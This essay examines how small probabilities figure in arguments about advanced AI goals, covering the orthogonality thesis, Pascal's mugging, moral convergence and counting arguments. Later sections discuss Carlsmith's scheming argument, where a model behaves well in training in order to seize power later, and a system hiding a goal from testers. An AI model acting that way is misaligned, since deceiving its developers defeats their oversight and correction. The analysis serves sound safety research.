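# Small probabilities in arguments about the goals of advanced AI

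## What separates a possible goal from a likely one?

Companies and universities train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do tasks, and more and more of those systems can plan and act with little supervision. If developers build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, a great deal will depend on those systems' goals. Some researchers expect advanced AI to have mostly the goals its developers intended, while others expect it to have goals that nobody chose, perhaps with disastrous results for people.

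Much of the dispute depends on small numbers. One common argument starts from the claim that only a tiny fraction of possible goals would be safe for people. Another starts from the hope that an AI that cared about people even slightly would leave them alone. Some people who make these arguments treat the small number as zero, and others let it decide the whole question. Either treatment may be right in a given case, but it needs a reason, which people often don't give.

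An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with a final goal, as a person might want money in order to travel. Saying that a machine "wants" an outcome means that it reliably picks the actions it predicts will bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything. In a standard example popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system's only final goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals include getting steel and electricity. A goal is misaligned if the developers did not intend it and would not want it, as would be true here if they had meant the system to run a stationery business sensibly and obey the managers. Paperclips stand in for any goal that people would find pointless.

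### What "possible" can mean

Whether such a system could exist depends on what "could" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what can or cannot be the case, each true for a different reason. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would break a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out.

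The weakest sense is logical possibility. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition: a claim is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. The paperclip system clears this very low bar, since its description contains no contradiction. (A system that wants only paperclips and also wants staples for their own sake does not clear it.)

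Physical possibility requires consistency with the laws of nature as well. A system that ships its paperclips faster than light is physically impossible. The ordinary paperclip system seems physically possible, because no known law forbids a machine that ranks its actions by the number of paperclips it expects from each. We can't settle by physics alone whether engineers could build a powerful one on purpose, or might build one by accident. That question is more like the one about the one-hour flight.

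Philosophers often call a claim possible when it is true in some possible world, meaning a complete way that things could have been. The claim counts as possible whether it is true in one strange world or in nearly all of them. So a possibility claim, a claim that something can exist or happen, doesn't give that thing any particular probability. The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is a possibility claim.

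The sense in which Fred cannot be the killer is closer to probability, because it concerns what someone's evidence rules out. What is possible in this sense also varies from person to person. Someone who has not looked out of the window must allow for both rain and sunshine, but someone who has looked need not. But this sense only separates claims that the evidence rules out from claims that it does not, and we need degrees of probability to decide how seriously to take the remaining claims.

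A probability is non-negligible when it is large enough to change what somebody should do. That threshold depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain is too small to justify carrying an umbrella, but the same chance that a wing will come off is enough to ground an aeroplane. A high probability, say well above one half, is a reason to expect the outcome. Somebody could consistently hold that the paperclip system is logically and physically possible, that the next powerful system has a non-negligible probability of having some misaligned goal, and that the probability of its final goal being paperclips is close to zero.

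### Credence and expected value

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person or an AI assigns to a claim. Some people object to credences about events that will happen once or never. They say probability properly describes draws from a well-behaved distribution, such as coloured balls from an urn of known contents, and nobody can draw a thousand futures and count how many end badly. The blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answers this objection, and its examples include whether AI will destroy humanity this century. People have to act before such questions are settled, and their actions show roughly how likely they thought each answer was. Stating a credence makes that judgement explicit but does not make it well founded.

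Credences affect decisions through expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm is about to hand a factory over to an AI system. Its engineers have a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the system wants only paperclips and will wreck the plant, at a cost of $50 million. The expected loss is $50 million ÷ 1,000, or $50,000. A test that would certainly catch the problem is therefore worth buying at $20,000 but not at $100,000. At the lower price, it is worth buying even though the engineers think it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of finding nothing.

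*The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, gives the usual case for multiplying in this way. According to the essay, a body of theorems implies that people either act as if they were maximising the expected value of whatever they care about, or make choices with some unattractive property. For example, they might pick A over B, then switch to B when somebody adds a third option, C. The theorems do not require anyone to write the numbers down.

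### Two opposite errors

Concluding that something will happen because it can is an old fallacy, which logicians call the appeal to possibility. One example is the argument that we should expect a powerful AI that wants only paperclips because nothing rules one out. That conclusion needs a probability, which the argument does not give. People sometimes defend the inference by adding that anything possible will happen eventually, which can be true under some conditions. If each new system has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of some defect, then the chance that at least one of 1,000 systems has it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But this calculation requires a definite probability for each system and assumes that it does not fall as developers learn, and we cannot infer either from the fact that the defect is possible.

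The opposite error is to ignore a possibility just because it is unlikely. For the firm with the factory, a 1-in-1,000 risk justified spending $20,000. In a subtler form of the error, someone who wants to ignore a possibility invents a probability small enough to permit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, suspects the physicist Enrico Fermi of something like this. As Yudkowsky recalls in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Fermi said that nuclear energy was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, about two years before he oversaw the construction of the first nuclear pile. Yudkowsky doubts that Fermi had any basis for the fifty years. He also doubts that a rule about multiplying small probabilities by large stakes would have helped, since Fermi could have made up a smaller probability. Yudkowsky is partly guessing about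 Fermi's state of mind, but even if he is wrong about Fermi, a sceptical estimate needs grounds as much as an alarming one does.

Both errors reduce a scale to two or three steps, and people seem to do this readily. In an experiment published in 2001, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked subjects how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical subject would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of the shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance, so a 99-fold drop in probability lowered the price by only 30%.

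### Never quite zero, and why that settles little

Statisticians named Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, which asked its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, citing a book by the statistician Dennis Lindley, gives the rule as assigning no event a probability of 1 unless logic can show it to be true, and none a probability of 0 unless logic can show it to be false. The rule therefore covers every contingent claim, meaning one that is true in some possible worlds and false in others, including claims about what a future AI will want.

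The reason for the rule is how evidence changes a credence. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Zero times any finite number is zero, so someone who starts at zero can never update, whatever they observe, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out.

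Two engineers are watching the factory. One starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000,000 that the system wants only paperclips, and the other starts with exactly 0. They then make seven independent observations, each ten times as probable if the system wants only paperclips as it would be otherwise. The first engineer's odds rise from about 1:1,000,000 to 10:1, a credence of roughly 91%. The second engineer's credence stays at 0, however many paperclips the system makes. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's own illustration. He advised leaving a one-in-a-million chance that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts could return with samples of the cheese without changing your mind.

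Yudkowsky (2008), in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, measures credences by the logarithm of their odds, in decibels, so that equal distances stand for equal amounts of evidence. A credence of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence a hundred times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20, which raises the credence to about 0.01. On the ordinary scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 are closer together than 0.502 and 0.503. On the logarithmic scale they are 10 decibels apart, at about 40 and 50, while 0.502 and 0.503 differ by only about 0.02 decibels. Zero and one are infinitely far out on this scale, so only infinitely strong evidence could move a credence to either. Yudkowsky concludes that they should not count as probabilities.

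That claim is much stronger than Cromwell's rule, and it causes problems, some of which he concedes. Standard probability theory requires the probabilities of all the alternatives to add up to 1, and it gives "A or not A" a probability of exactly 1. It also gives a probability of 0 to some things that can happen. If a dart is equally likely to hit any point on a board, each exact point has probability 0, yet the dart lands somewhere. The argument about AI goals doesn't need the stronger claim, because Lindley's version already rules out giving the paperclip system a credence of exactly zero merely because it sounds silly.

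A person who admits that the credence is above zero has granted almost nothing. In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, Yudkowsky describes a man who did not believe in evolution and suggested that humans and chimpanzees might share their DNA by coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like two to the power of 750 million to one, and the man replied, "But there's still a chance, right?" Yudkowsky admits that he no longer knows where he got the figure, and that people who calculate such extreme odds are wrong far more often than the odds allow. He still thinks the reply is a bad one, because the man was treating any argument short of certainty as one he could ignore, and by that standard he could also ignore a probability of 90%.

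Cromwell's rule itself gives a further reason not to expect an outcome merely because its probability is above zero. The rule assigns a nonzero probability to a first superintelligent system that wants only paperclips, to one that wants only staples, and to one that wants only human welfare. These possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and across a million such rivals the average can be no higher than one in a million. Since all of them have a nonzero probability, that fact gives no reason to expect any one of them over the others.

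### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probability by value corrects the habit of ignoring whatever is unlikely, but it leads to strange conclusions when applied without limit. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this arrow notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with that many layers. 3^^^^3 is too large for any useful comparison.

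The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying 3^^^^3 by any ordinary small probability still gives an enormous number. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor in which hypotheses are less probable if they need longer computer programs to describe them. A very short program can specify a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the stranger, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to calculate faithfully would not, and that tiny differences between far-fetched scenarios would outweigh everything else in its choices. He said he had no satisfactory solution.

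Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to repay him with magic. Pascal values the ten livres in it at one happy day of life, which the two men agree to call 1 Util. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain, less the cost of the wallet, is

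10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 Utils,

and Pascal, who can find no flaw in the mathematics, hands the wallet over. Infinity plays no part in the sum, which sets the case apart from Pascal's Wager, the historical Pascal's argument for belief in God from the infinite value of heaven.

It matters that the mugger gets Pascal to commit to a probability before naming the prize. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal had been more careful: he allowed a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back and a much lower chance of getting 20,000. If he had kept cutting his credence a hundredfold whenever the promise grew a hundredfold, the deal would never have become better than fair. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person's credence must fall that fast, and about whether one may treat a small enough probability as zero. The puzzle also works without magic. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour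 (2021) has a mugger ask for a pint of beer, and builds the case on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it.

### Five small numbers

In arguments about AI goals, "one in a thousand" can be a figure for at least five different things.

- The share of possible goals that are safe is a proportion of a space of possibilities, so it depends on how one measures that space, and it becomes a probability only with a further assumption about how AI systems come by their goals.
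- The weight of a concern within an AI's values is how much the system cares about one thing compared with others, which is a matter of degree and not of chance.
- An AI's own credence in a hypothesis is a belief of the system about the world, for example that somebody is testing it, and it can be badly wrong.
- Our credence that an AI has a given goal is a belief of ours about the system, and it can change overnight while the system stays exactly as it was.
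- The rate at which a model shows a behaviour is a frequency, which testers estimate by counting over many runs under particular conditions.

The rate at which a system misbehaves is easy to confuse with the credence that it has a particular goal. Suppose that testers run the factory system 1,000 times, and in one run it diverts steel that its managers had set aside for repairs. This rate of 1 in 1,000 does not imply that the credence that the system wants only paperclips should also be 1 in 1,000. The system might have that goal in every run and hide it in all but one, or it might have misread an instruction once and not have that goal at all.

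The weight an AI gives human welfare is also different from the probability that it cares about human welfare at all. If an AI is certain to give human welfare a thousandth of the weight in its values, people can ask how much they would benefit from that thousandth. If there is instead a 1-in-1,000 chance that the AI cares only about human welfare, and otherwise it does not care about it at all, then there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that people would get no benefit from its values.

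## What does the orthogonality thesis say about the goals AI will have?

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim about what goals an AI could have. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ...". He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If they were the two axes of a graph, every point on it would stand for a possible agent.

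Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system whose only goal is to get paperclips is intelligent in this sense if it is good at getting them, and it needn't be wise or reasonable. Bostrom illustrated this difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner.

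The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. That doesn't mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people.

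Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. This claim may be a reason to worry, but it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis and needs its own evidence. Bostrom also thinks people could often predict a system's goals, for instance because competent designers chose them or because the system began as a copy of a human brain. The thesis is therefore compatible with our knowing a good deal about a particular AI's goals.

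### What the thesis refutes

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong found the opposite belief surprisingly common. One of his examples is Kornai, who started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. If a principle like this controlled how machines behave, developers could make an AI safe just by making it intelligent enough.

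Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues against such guarantees with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, look for the plans that would produce the most, and remember to eat and do scientific research along the way. A machine could make the same estimates and act on them without being paid. It would need to know how many paperclips each plan would produce, but it would not need to believe that paperclips are good.

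The orthogonality thesis resembles the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire as well. Bostrom takes Hume's view as support for the thesis but does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a very intelligent system might never form those beliefs, or might have another desire strong enough to override them.

The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it could be true whether 99% or 1% of the powerful AI systems that people build care about people. Arbital says explicitly that the thesis is about the space of possible designs and has no bearing on whether researchers would want to build a paperclip maker or a nice AI. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not supply good goals, so designers must work carefully to put them in.

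### Stronger readings

Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and others are so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He sets these aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He defends a weaker claim for the systems that people could build, which is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have.

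His arguments mostly describe ways to build a superintelligence with a particular goal. One begins with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Somebody could attach it to a human-level AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then take the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to hold that nobody could ever build an Oracle. They also have to explain why builders who foresaw a change in the system's goals, and did everything they could to prevent it, would always fail.

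These are good reasons to think that a determined builder could produce almost any goal, though Armstrong admits that they work less well against the suggestion that some large categories of goals are out of reach. They give hardly any reason to think that builders who want something else will produce paperclip makers by accident. "Extremely little constraint" describes which goals are possible, and some possible goals may still be much more likely than others. A die loaded to land on six 95% of the time can still show any face, but people should expect a six.

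Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips is possible. In the strong form, that agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any agent. For example, people couldn't make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid. But if people could achieve an outcome for pay, an agent that wanted it for its own sake could do at least as well. The strong form would be false if, say, a paperclip maker could keep its goal only by having a blind spot about how pointless paperclips are, which made it a worse scientist.

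The strong form is more open to doubt than the weak one. Arbital reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend), thought the strong form had a significant chance of being wrong. He hypothesized that only some goals stay stable when a powerful real-world system reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. A commenter on the article says that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. Doubting the thesis therefore doesn't by itself give us reason to expect AI to be safe.

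Even the strong form of the thesis is about someone who understands minds well enough to design one. Developers today train their systems instead, and training could heavily favour some goals even if a perfect designer could give a system any goal equally easily.

The thesis also has a probabilistic reading, on which a system's intelligence is no evidence of what it probably wants. The name encourages this reading, since people often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Some people then add that safe goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals and conclude that AI will almost certainly be misaligned. That is a counting argument and needs its own support. People can easily adopt the probabilistic reading without noticing. For example, someone might successfully defend the claim that an intelligent AI could have the goal of making paperclips, then draw conclusions that would follow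 only if intelligence and goals were statistically independent.

An argument for taking AI risk seriously needs something between these readings. Arbital lists two premises that the thesis supports: that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. These premises remove a reason for complacency, but the argument must also show that the methods developers actually use have a non-negligible chance of producing dangerous goals. A 5% chance, to take an invented figure, would justify a great deal of caution and still be compatible with a strong tendency for intelligent systems to have good goals.

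### Would a very intelligent system work out what is good?

Moral convergence is the view that sufficiently intelligent systems will end up with morally good goals, whatever their developers do. Some people think this must happen, and others think it only probably will. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung examines two arguments for moral convergence.

According to the first, moral reasoning is closely connected to other kinds of reasoning, so a system that is better than people at everything else will also be better at ethics. In a careful version of this argument, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests, based partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from caring about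 it. A superintelligent system could write the best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could also reconsider that goal, but it would judge the change by its current goal, and abandoning that goal would usually result in fewer paperclips.

This is convincing about a system that already wants only paperclips, but less so against Railton, whose hypothesis is about what systems acquire while they learn. If learning to understand the world tends to bring some concern for others, few systems will want only paperclips in the first place. Dung grants that such a conclusion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis and would still undermine arguments for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad).

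Dung does have some evidence about learning. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it, and they can choose almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points very skillfully by moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing the game as its makers intended. So, at least in games, high ability can be combined with very silly targets. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use any reward they chose to train the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The evidence also depends on treating the reward as the system's goal, but a trained system may end up with a different goal.

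Morality might affect how a system pursues its goal even if it did not determine the goal. The LessWrong post *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts Hume's separation of facts from values as a strong argument about final goals but considers it a weak one about how a system pursues them. This matters for risk because a paperclip maker that refused to hurt anyone would pose little danger. But a system that understands why people object to harm may still be willing to cause it, so Dung's point about motivation applies to means as well as ends.

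The second argument that Dung examines starts from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If people can know these truths, a superintelligence presumably would know them. The argument adds moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Together these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41), but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the overlap smaller. The share of specialists who hold a view also can't be read directly as the probability that it is true.

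Dung also argues that internalism doesn't show that an advanced AI would act morally, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics might be unmoved by ethics, but they say that such a person is not really making moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung says is "not comforting."

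A moral realist can put the case in terms of general reasoning instead. A system able to take over the world would have to master mathematics, and nobody finds mathematical facts by looking at them through a telescope. If it can discover those, why not moral facts? People have used reflection to overcome instincts that evolution gave them, and a trained AI might likewise outgrow whatever its training gave it. It doesn't help to answer that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maker. We can also imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, and we still expect a very intelligent AI to accept evolution. (The realist's wager, on which an AI should act as if something matters in case it does, is a separate argument.)

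The argument that intelligent AIs would converge on good goals is weakest in its step from knowing a moral fact to acting on it. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar for greater intelligence to correct. If "intelligent" is defined to include caring about the right things, the conclusion is true only by definition. Reasoning can also make bad values more coherent without making them better. But these replies show only that convergence could fail. Someone who finds them fairly strong might be 85% confident in moral realism and about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis, and no argument so far shows that this is a clear mistake.

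### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize how people combine the thesis with other premises. The usual argument for existential risk, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, and that superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk. They accept both premises, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

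Müller and Cannon also think the argument can't be repaired by choosing one meaning of "intelligence". A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might revise them. A purely instrumental one would be like today's programs for the board game Go, which play superbly and threaten nobody, because they never reason about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about things outside the game and work out, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. If it can also work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, Müller and Cannon ask, why can't it work out that some things are more important than winning at Go?

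The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent system could consider all these thoughts, but denies that doing so would usually change its goal. To decide whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, the system needs a standard of "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. He allows odd exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the system switched to protecting ecosystems, and offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching, the system would rewrite its own goal because that would result in more paperclips.

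Häggström's reply shows that both premises can use the same kind of intelligence, so the argument need not be invalid. But the reply assumes a system with a single fixed goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow view, Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to maximise paperclips. That makes the goal stable by definition. It doesn't establish how many real systems will have such goals and how many will be more like people, who, according to Häggström, are easier to influence because they lack a clear view of their own final goals. Müller and Cannon end by saying that they could well be wrong and that the risk deserves study.

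### Would competition weed out pointless goals?

The April 2026 post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a newer objection that doesn't rely on morality. It grants that a highly intelligent system devoted to making paperclips is logically possible, but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition would plausibly produce one. Such a system must keep reinterpreting "paperclip", an everyday human concept, as its understanding of physics changes. It must also reject changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted. The author expects it to lose to rivals that value intelligence and options for their own sake, since they have neither burden. Humans are a partial precedent in the author's view, because evolution selected them for reproduction but they also developed birth control, monasteries and category theory.

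How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap, which the post doesn't estimate. A commenter on the Arbital article sketched a simple model in which two projects race, the more productive one takes over the world, and luck typically changes a project's productivity by about a factor of two. In this model, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. A handicap that small would matter only if the contest lasted long enough for luck to average out. The post's author accepts that a system with a pointless goal might need to win only once, if it could then suppress all its rivals, and calls this the real crux. The author replies that holding on to power forever would itself take constant thought. That is a fair point, but humans might be extinct long before such a system lost power.

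Defenders of the thesis can also say that it was never a prediction about competition, which is true of Bostrom's version. The objection still applies to anyone who uses the thesis as a forecast, but it offers little reassurance. Its author expects the winners of the competition to pursue more and more intelligence and doesn't promise that people will be safe. Such a system might have no use for us, and its goal would still be misaligned, though less arbitrary than making paperclips.

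*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", arguing that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things, it argues, the two evolved together, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may well be true of organisms, but Bostrom had already drawn the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that we can guess at an intelligent alien's motives because it evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not share that history. The scenarios also require only one powerful system with a bad goal, not an absolute separation between intelligence and values. A strong correlation between the two would make such a system rarer but wouldn't rule it out.

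### From 1% to 50%

Suppose that someone reads all this and raises their credence in moral convergence from 1% to 50%. Let *c* be that credence, and let *r* be the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if convergence is false. If convergence would make AI completely safe, then

remaining risk = (1 − *c*) × *r*.

With *r* at 20%, the remaining risk falls from 19.8% to 10%. The values of *r* are illustrative, and the last column gives the result for someone nearly certain of convergence.

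| Risk if convergence is false | Credence in convergence 1% | 50% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% | 45% | 0.45% |
| 20% | 19.8% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1.98% | 1% | 0.01% |

Raising one's credence in convergence from 1% to 50% is a very large change of mind about philosophy, and it cuts the risk roughly in half. Someone who was almost sure of disaster should no longer be, but someone who thought the risk was 20% should still treat it as one of the most serious that people face. Lowering that 20% to 0.1% would take a 99.5% credence in convergence, which none of the arguments above comes close to justifying.

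The halving is also the most favourable case, because it assumes that convergence would make AI completely safe. Advanced systems might converge on goals that give no weight to people, or converge only once they were far more intelligent than people, after a less capable system had already done the damage. If *s* is the risk that remains when convergence is true, we have to add *c* × *s* to the total. With *c* at 50%, *r* at 20% and *s* at 10%, the total is (50% × 20%) + (50% × 10%), or 15%.

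The credence in the formula should be the credence in moral convergence, which can differ from the credence that the orthogonality thesis is false. The thesis could fail in the way Christiano describes, with human-friendly goals among the impossible ones. A person could also be certain of the thesis and still think, as Railton does, that intelligent systems will probably be moral. The risk *r* must also be estimated on the assumption that convergence is false. If a forecaster's 20% already allows for a 50% chance of convergence, halving it would count that chance twice.

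## If most possible goals are bad, is a bad goal likely?

Some people get from the orthogonality thesis to a forecast by counting goals. In its simplest form, the counting argument is:

1. A powerful AI could have any of an enormous number of final goals.
2. Only a tiny fraction of those goals would be safe for people.
3. We know of nothing that favours the safe goals over the rest.
4. So a powerful AI will almost certainly have an unsafe goal.

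The first premise is close to the orthogonality thesis. The second is plausible if an AI that doesn't care about people would be dangerous to them, since most goals anyone could write down (more staples, more hydrogen, longer lists of prime numbers) don't mention people. The step to the conclusion uses the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them.

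The third premise looks false, because developers use training to favour some goals over others. The usual answer is that many different goals would lead to good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they expect training to produce goals unlike ours. The book's website gives this reason why an AI would steer toward something other than what its developers trained it to steer toward: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

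### Counting schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) made this kind of argument more precise. Scheming here means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for other ends. Developers usually train a model by gradient descent. They start with random values for its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and repeatedly nudge them in whatever direction improves the model's score.

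Suppose they score a model by how many gold coins it collects. A model that isn't scheming will score highly only if it wants gold coins or something very close to them, such as round gold things or the score itself. But a model that wants paperclips could also score highly, if it understands its situation and expects that collecting coins now will help it get paperclips later. So could a model that wants staples. Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument generalizes from cases like this:

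1. Models that aren't scheming need fairly specific goals in order to score highly in training.
2. Schemers can score highly with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score highly than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming is a good way to gain power, but it may not be, for instance because training might keep changing a model's goal even while the model is scheming. Carlsmith hesitates mainly over the last step, which treats training as a random pick from all the high-scoring models. Training might favour non-schemers as a class. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some evidence about where he went, but it doesn't make the odds ten to one, because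 Bob may prefer Mexican food. Similarly, people can build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one.

Training can easily overcome even a huge imbalance in the number of goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, or about 10³⁰ to 1. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps could cancel the imbalance, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. However, the steps will remove schemers only if something about scheming lowers a model's score.

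Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument:

1. A model could apparently become a schemer in lots of ways and still score highly, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, unless we have some further account of why training won't produce a schemer, we should give the possibility substantial weight.

He admits that this is informal and unprincipled, but it explains a good part of his credence in scheming (about 25% for one kind of advanced system). The number of possible schemers still matters, since he wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get a raise, which only one very odd goal would lead to. He also worries that he may find the argument persuasive mainly because people around him take scheming seriously. At most, the hazy argument shows that the probability of scheming is not negligible,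 which is far short of showing that scheming is almost certain.

### Why don't neural networks just memorize?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove something false. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI, overfits if it memorizes its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. It generalizes if it also gets new examples right. Their parallel argument is:

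1. Networks that generalize have to give fairly specific outputs on examples they haven't seen.
2. Networks that overfit can give almost any outputs on those examples.
3. So more possible networks overfit than generalize.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

Researchers once commonly believed something like this about networks with more parameters than training examples. To show how badly it fails, Belrose and Pope use a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. One way for a network to behave is to give some particular answer, right or wrong, to every pair. The number of such ways is

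19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 1.10 × 10^(430,100,828).

The network trained on only 992 problems. That leaves 99,999,008 pairs on which it could answer anything, so the number of ways to get every training problem right is

19,999^(99,999,008) ≈ 2.75 × 10^(430,096,561).

Exactly one of these functions is addition. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share that get more than half of the remaining problems right, but it was too small for standard high-precision software. A calculation using logarithms puts it at very roughly 1 in 10^(185,000,000). Networks trained on this task generalize anyway. Wider networks also usually generalize better in practice, whereas counting implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can represent more functions and nearly all of the extra ones are bad.

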